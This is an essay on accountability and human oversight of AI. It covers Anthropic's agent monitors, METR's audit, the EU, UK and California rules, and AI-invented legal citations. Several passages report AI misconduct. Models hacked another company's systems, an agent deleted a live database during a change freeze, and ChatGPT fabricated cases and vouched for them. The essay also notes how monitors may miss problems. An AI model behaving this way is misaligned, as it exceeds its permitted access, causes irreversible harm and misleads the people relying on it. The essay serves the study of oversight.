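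The test covered only two questions, and people who have spent months on a question may grade an answer harshly if it differs from their own. But the graders had worked on the same questions themselves and didn't depend on the agents for their opinion, a strength that most of Anthropic's internal measures lack. If Kirgis and colleagues had counted only completed experiments and working code, both projects would have looked like successes.

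In Moor's terms, a program's speed is a clear standard, while how convincing or important a finding is remains a fuzzy one. Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust, although it suspects that models will learn to do this too. If they did, somebody would still have to establish that they could, and a fixed score wouldn't be enough.

### The responsibility gap and two replies

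In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines cause harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. His paper *The responsibility gap* starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they could know about and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do if the owner follows the manual, so the maker is responsible for faults and the owner for misuse. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it gains experience. One that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve, and its makers can't remove those mistakes beforehand. If neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted the harm, it seems unjust to blame either, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic.

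His argument fits today's AI agents much better than it fits Horizon or Robodebt, because an agent may do something that nobody chose or even imagined.

The usual reply is that whoever decided to deploy the machine must answer for what it does. Someone who takes a badly trained dog to a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite and that she could have used a lead. A company that runs an AI agent likewise decides what the agent can reach, who watches it, and whether to run it at all, so the company can be responsible for the agent's act without having foreseen that particular act.

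A Canadian tribunal took roughly this view in 2024, in a case that Li and colleagues describe. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, though the airline did not allow this. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

This reply is convincing about who must explain the harm and put it right, but less so about blame. If a company took every precaution a reasonable expert would suggest and its system still did something unprecedented, its engineers were not negligent. Matthias is right that in such cases there may be no one to blame. But responsibility also includes the duty to answer for what happened, and that duty remains however unpredictable the system was.

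The philosopher John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that people should sometimes welcome them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions where every option wrongs somebody, such as which of two patients gets the only ventilator. A doctor who makes that choice may feel guilty for years, and others may blame her for an outcome she couldn't have avoided. Handing the choice to a machine could spare her some of that guilt and blame.

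Danaher's argument is humane, but it depends on the choice really being tragic. A hospital that bought too few ventilators could also describe the result as nobody's fault. Susienka would add that the patient who loses is owed a decision by somebody who feels how serious it is, so relieving the doctor deprives the patient of that. Danaher's case seems strongest where the people affected have openly agreed to the machine's rule in advance, though those who wrote the rule still have to defend it.

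In 2026 OpenAI answered questions at an Australian parliamentary hearing about an incident involving its AI and an online portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme. Matthias's argument would protect OpenAI only if nobody could have foreseen that kind of event, which has become hard for any AI company to claim. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by early September OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Danaher's argument doesn't help OpenAI either, because nobody faced a tragic choice that a machine could make for them.

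The deployment reply fits best, because Parliament questioned the company and nobody seriously proposed questioning the model. A hearing is only part of accountability, though. Members of parliament can make a company explain itself in public, but they have to rely on what it tells them unless someone independent has seen its records.

### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic has described how it monitors its own AI agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system checks what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human.

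Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one to two million. No company could hire enough people to read them all, so automated monitoring is clearly better than hardly any monitoring.

But people see only what the automated systems select, so these figures don't show what the systems miss. A low rate of blocked actions might mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor allows too much. To find out, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If a problem affected one transcript in a thousand, they would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company with 30,000 agents could manage that much reading.

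Anthropic also announced in September 2026 that it would embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like the 26% figure. This would solve much of the problem of Claude grading itself, if the evaluators have time to make their own ratings. Ghaffary reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also said AI companies should rely on independent evaluators.

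METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of that figure.

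In informal polls, employees at the company estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company. It found that research still advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which suggests that it does more than approve the company's claims. METR found that Anthropic's published risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed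 a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The arrangement had a serious limit because Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that wasn't already public. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, which would increase the danger METR is worried about.

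That is a real reason, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to several independent groups, or to a government body, so that the public needn't rely on METR alone. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which helps its independence, but it receives access and computing credit from the companies it works with and needs them to invite it back.

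McCandlish described METR's assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators, so in early November 2026 the main promise was still mostly untested. Its value will depend especially on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish a finding the company would rather keep private. The tasks Anthropic listed for them don't include stopping anything. Kuflik's background oversight requires somebody who can withdraw a machine's authority, and under this plan that power stays with the company.

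### Checking and setting the standard

Since people can't check everything that thousands of agents produce, they need to decide which part of oversight they can safely hand over. Li and colleagues argue that an institution may delegate the work and much of the checking, but people must keep the authority to set and revise the standard. A machine can test whether a program meets its specification, but if it could also change the specification, it could make any program pass.

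When a coding agent writes a program, software can check whether the code compiles and meets explicit requirements, so people only need to make sure beforehand that those requirements are the right ones. Where tests cover only part of what the program does, people should audit samples. A long series of edits needs checks along the way and before any step that can't be undone. In 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a firm's live database during a freeze on changes. If the requirements are in dispute, a person with the authority to settle them must do so, and the AI should only advise.

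Li and colleagues also offer a formula for how many steps an agent may take between checks. If each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p^L*. Somebody chooses the lowest acceptable value for this, τ, and the largest number of steps is then:

*L\** = ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13 steps, because 0.95^13 is about 0.51 and 0.95^14 is about 0.49. A run of 100 steps would then have eight checks. If each check repairs 99% of the faulty stretches, the chance that at least one stretch stays faulty is at most 3.8%.

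The formula alone doesn't prove that frequent checks are better. Under the same assumptions, a single check at the end leaves a fault only about 1% of the time, because only one check can fail. But a reviewer who faces 100 steps at once, almost certainly with a mistake somewhere, is unlikely to repair the work as reliably as one who faces 13. If she succeeded only 80% of the time, the single check would leave a fault in about 20% of runs. So the case for frequent checks depends on how well people review long pieces of work, which a company has to measure, and on whether anyone can undo the steps taken between checks.

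Human checks can also make things worse. Li and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So a company may be right to remove people from a routine check that a machine does better. This doesn't affect the claim about who sets the standard, which concerns authority rather than accuracy.

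The division is hard to maintain because whoever applies a standard also interprets it. Anthropic's judge counts a session as successful if the user didn't need to correct Claude. Users might correct Claude less because its work is better or because they have stopped reading it, and either would count as an improvement. If the company then trains or selects models by that measure, the definition of good code has changed without anyone deciding to change it, much as ICLR's criteria may have shifted through AI-written reviews. People keep control of a standard only if they check from time to time whether the measure still reflects what they want.

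Anthropic's staff wrote the early warning threshold and decide whether the company has crossed it, which satisfies the rule that humans must set the standard. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine whether a standard is legitimate, and they leave that question to society. If the danger extends to people who have never used Claude, they have a good claim to a say in where the threshold lies, and a company can't give them that say just by keeping its own staff in charge.

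## Laws that keep a person responsible

Legislatures have mostly used two methods to keep people responsible when an institution delegates to a computer. One is to require a human to take part in the decision or review it. The other is to let professionals use any tools they like but hold them to a duty they can't pass on, as courts do with a lawyer who signs a document.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

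Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. France applied a similar idea to its courts in 1978, two years after Weizenbaum's book, by forbidding them to base an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile.

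The right has three exceptions. An organisation may let a computer make the decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards of its own.

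The rule covers only decisions made "solely" by computer, so a bank might escape it by having a clerk click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends. European data protection regulators have said that such a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, but the rule is harder to apply when one company runs the computer and another employs the clerk.

That was the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its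 customers made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right, nobody owed her an explanation, because the lender had made the decision and only SCHUFA had the information needed to explain it. The court closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with low scores in almost all cases. Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies.

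Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that a score did not obviously count as a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A future case might therefore depend on how often a bank departs from the score. This test is imperfect because a clerk who studies every file and agrees with a reliable score 98% of the time leaves almost the same record as one who reads nothing.

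In February 2025 the same court ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. If the credit agency claims that this information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Such a rule would have helped the subpostmasters.

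### The British version

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles appear in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and ministers were still bringing them into force in early 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This is clearer than the EU wording, because a clerk who only clicks "approve" plainly isn't meaningfully involved.

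In other ways the British rules are weaker. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions, with some exceptions. Britain now generally allows them, and keeps a ban with exceptions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, an organisation has to tell people about the decision, let them respond, and let them get a human to intervene and contest the result. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could lower the standard without passing a new Act.

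Under both versions, the right to contest a decision applies only if no human was properly involved in it. Someone whose file a tired official read badly may therefore have less protection under these articles than someone whose file nobody read. This also gives an organisation that wants to avoid challenges a reason to employ reviewers who do just enough to count as properly involved.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

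The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not depend on whether a human already takes part. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in its current form, the provider has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

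- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a statute, but it requires only awareness of that bias. An overseer could know about automation bias and still suffer from it, much as the pilots in the engine-fire experiment broke a rule they believed in. A provider could meet this part of the article with a training slide, because the article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch.

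The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because Skitka's two-person crews, who worked side by side, did no better than people alone. But two people who separately look at the same blurred photograph can still make the same mistake. The Act also lets national or EU law drop the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, even though a false match in those fields can get someone locked up.

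None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Duties for stand-alone systems, including those for hiring and education, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules start on 2 August 2028. Someone rejected by a hiring program in 2026 may therefore be able to use Article 22 of the GDPR but can't yet rely on Article 14 of the AI Act.

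The same regulation did not change the wording of Article 14, but it weakened a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take steps to help staff develop that knowledge. The stated reason was the burden on smaller firms.

### California's rule on firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027 employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, a human reviewer has to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

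The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) accepts corroboration that falls short of verification. The reviewer may rely on personnel files, samples of the employee's work, interviews with witnesses or the data that went into the system. Suppose a warehouse program recommends firing a man because he scanned too few parcels. His manager looks up the scans, sees that the number is low, and confirms the recommendation. If his scanner was faulty, she has repeated the program's mistake, which she might have discovered in a minute by asking him or a coworker nearby.

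National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer could claim that a score was only one factor among several, and so avoid the duty to corroborate it. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once somebody shows that it used an automated system for a disciplinary decision. The employer then has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. In the Post Office prosecutions, by contrast, the accused had to cast doubt on the computer.

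The employee gets a written notice, the name of a person to contact and, on request, a description of the data about him that the system used. He has no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. The civil penalty is $500 for each violation, less than a week's pay at the state's minimum wage, although courts can award further damages and legal fees.

Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in October 2025 as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The new law therefore doesn't help a job applicant whose CV no human opens, or a delivery driver who really is an independent contractor and whose account an app deactivates.

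### Whether overseers can do what the law expects

All these rules assume that a person told to oversee a computer can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that this assumption is mostly false. Some policies banned solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials could override the computer, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green thought few were backed by evidence that people could do the job.

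He also argued that such policies do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and the company that sells the algorithm can call it merely advisory. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, even though its maker kept its workings secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. It had no evidence that judges who read the warnings could disregard a bad score, but it accepted the program because it trusted their discretion.

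Later experiments largely support Green's doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

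The overseers may not have been careless, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose a system rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of equally qualified men. Each rejected woman has some weakness in her application that could explain the result, so a clerk who sees ten files a day can't notice the pattern. An auditor with 5,000 decisions in a spreadsheet could find it in an afternoon. To catch this kind of error, a law would need to have someone review many decisions together, not just each one separately.

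People can fail to correct large biases too. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants, in some cases with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with an unbiased one, they chose applicants of different races at about the same rate. When the system strongly favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers with no job to fill. Professional recruiters might have been more suspicious, though the Italian and German professionals give little reason to expect that.

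*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. The staff didn't know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

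Unlike most of the experimental subjects, the staff in Allegheny County could form a view that didn't come from the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. They had also done the job before the score existed. This was one fault at one agency, but it suggests that legislators who require a human overseer should also specify what evidence she must have.

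### The person closest to the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described people who have responsibility without the means to exercise it. She argued that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The phrase, which Susienka takes up, refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

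A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her description in some respects. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software had failed to classify her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one some months earlier. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

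The Uber driver deserved some of the blame, since her whole job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed the kind of long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge had warned about. A court that looks only at the last few seconds before a crash will nearly always find the driver at fault.

Article 14 could lead to the same result in an office. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. Suppose the instructions require a benefits officer to examine each recommendation critically, but her manager gives her 90 seconds per case. If something goes wrong, the provider can produce its manual and the agency its training records, while she can only say that she didn't have time.

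### Proof before use, and the right to contest

Under Green's alternative, a public body would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before adopting one. If it relies on human oversight to make the system safe, it would also have to show by experiment that its staff can provide that oversight. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and approve or reject it.

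A benefits agency might test this by giving 50 officers a few hundred old cases for which the agency knows the correct outcomes, with errors planted in the computer's recommendations. If the officers caught 80% of the errors, the agency could publish that figure and argue that it was good enough. If they caught 15%, it would have to improve the system, give officers more time or better evidence, or abandon the plan. The test would cost far less than a scandal, but the agency would need to repeat it because officers may grow less careful once they know the system.

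Robodebt exposed a weakness in this approach. Ministers approved that scheme too, but the proposal they approved no longer mentioned averaging. Approval is a poor safeguard when the approvers aren't told how a scheme works. Publishing the test results so that outsiders could examine them would make this kind of deception harder, though not impossible.

Defenders of the existing laws have a good reply to Green. They can say that human involvement is meant to give the affected person somebody to argue with, as well as to catch errors. Article 22 lets that person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. This can work even if the reviewer is no better than average at spotting the computer's mistakes, because the person who complains brings new evidence. The Robodebt recipients, for example, knew which months they had worked. An official who heard this from one of them and had the power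 to act on it wouldn't have needed to find the error independently.

This supports having a person review decisions after a complaint much more than it supports having one watch a screen all day. But review after a complaint helps only those who complain. Many people who received Robodebt notices never responded, and people who don't respond are often ill, have moved house or find official letters hard to understand. A right to contest decisions protects them only if someone also checks a sample of uncontested decisions.

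It seems reasonable for a law to require an institution to prove beforehand that its system and its overseers work, and to let people challenge the result. Green's criticism is strongest against a law that treats the presence of a human as enough, without requiring evidence or an effective appeal.

### Duties that lawyers can't pass on

The second method puts less weight on who or what produced the work. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, whether she wrote it herself, had a junior write it or copied it from a chatbot. Courts relied on this duty long before AI, and LLMs have since tested it severely by inventing cases.

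The best-known example is *Mata v Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee. His lawyers cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. He later said he hadn't realised it could make cases up. A colleague signed the filing without checking it. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, both men at first stood by the citations.

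Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under existing rules. He said that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that the rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

In June 2025 the English High Court considered two such cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it, although clients normally rely on their solicitors for legal research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that, in the worst cases, lawyers could face prosecution for contempt or a police investigation.

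The court also said that guidance alone had not worked. Heads of chambers and managing partners would have to take practical steps to make sure lawyers checked their work, and in future cases the court would ask whether they had taken them. This moves some of the duty from the individual to the institution, as Green wants, but individual lawyers remain responsible.

In *Cork v Smith* (2026), the High Court criticised a law firm for submitting AI-generated material without adequately checking it. According to Mondaq's commentary, the judge objected to the failure to check, not to the use of AI.

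In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors such as invented quotations. In letters published that October, they explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool, in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate said a second clerk would now review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Neither judge faced a fine, although an invented quotation can do more damage in a court order than in a brief, because the order binds people.

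California made this duty law on the day it passed the law on firing. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. A lawyer responsible for a filing must personally verify every citation in it, and lawyers must tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Courts will continue to hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, except in exceptional circumstances. A third law signed that day, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgement of a licensed professional.

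### Why clear responsibility has not stopped the errors

Lawyers can no longer claim that they don't know AI systems invent cases, or that they are unsure who is responsible when it happens. Yet Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, had recorded more than 120 decisions by May 2025 and nearly 500 by October 2025, and the total has kept rising. In July 2026, *SB 574* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, still described "a steady stream of cases" involving careless lawyers and judges.

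These figures don't show that lawyers are getting more careless, because the number of recorded cases also depends on how many filings use AI and how many of the invented cases somebody catches. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that lawyers use AI in 10,000 filings one year, that 2% of those contain an invented case, and that courts catch a fifth of them. The database gains 40 entries. Two years later, lawyers use AI in 60,000 filings and check them more carefully, so only 1% contain an invented case, but courts now catch two fifths of them. The database gains 240 entries, six times as many as before, even though the error rate has halved.

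All three numbers have probably changed. Lawyers use AI far more than in 2023, and their opponents have learned to look for invented cases, since finding one can discredit a whole argument. Many of the recorded incidents also involve people who represent themselves. They may have used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer, and they have no professional licence to lose, so a lawyer's duties can't explain what they do.

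Researchers could settle the question fairly easily. Whether a case exists is a clear standard in Moor's sense, and software can look up a citation in a legal database within seconds. They could take random samples of filings from 2022, 2024 and 2026 and count the citations that match no case in the database. This would give the actual rate of invented cases, including those nobody had noticed, and show whether it differs between lawyers and people without a lawyer.

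Even if the rate is falling, hundreds of lawyers have risked their careers to save the few minutes it takes to look up a case. Huang and colleagues' model suggests one reason. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to check the citations in a brief, there is a 2% chance that one is invented, and there is a 30% chance that somebody would notice if it were. With a $5,000 fine, the expected cost of not checking is 0.02 × 0.30 × $5,000 = $30. If lost clients and embarrassment bring the damage to $50,000, the expected cost is $300, which may be less than she charges for the hour. If the court ran every citation through a database on arrival, an invented one would almost certainly be caught, and the expected cost would rise to about $1,000. Raising the chance of detection could therefore get more lawyers to check their citations than raising the fine would.

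The calculation leaves out the client, who may lose his case if she doesn't check the AI's work. Most lawyers would say they check for the client's sake. The calculation also assumes she sees a risk. A lawyer who has used an AI tool 40 times without finding an error may put the chance of an error at close to zero.

Several people may also handle the same work. In a 2025 insurance case in California, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief without knowing where the citations came from. Nobody at either firm checked them. The retired judge handling the dispute was interested enough to look up two of the decisions and found that they didn't exist. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. He also admitted that the brief had nearly persuaded him, so the false cases could have ended up in a court order.

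The lawyers in these cases don't seem to be moral crumple zones. A lawyer can make time to look up a case and can refuse to sign. The safety driver had no comparable powers over Uber's software, and a clerk with an unexplained credit score can't inspect the formula. A duty that nobody can pass on is fair when its holder can carry it out. Most partners in a law firm can, but a junior whose supervisor wants the brief within the hour is less able to, so it is sensible to hold the firm responsible too, as California and the English court do.

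A rule about citations also covers only the mistakes that are easiest to find. The greater concern in Mondaq's commentary is that advice loses its qualifications as lawyers use AI to shorten and rewrite it. A tax adviser might write that a scheme is lawful provided the company has no office abroad. An AI system turns the note into a letter, then into a summary for the board that leaves out the condition. Every case cited in the summary exists, so the adviser who signs it has broken no rule about invented citations. Finding the mistake requires comparing the summary with the original note, which takes much longer than looking up a case, and a court is unlikely to do that for the adviser.
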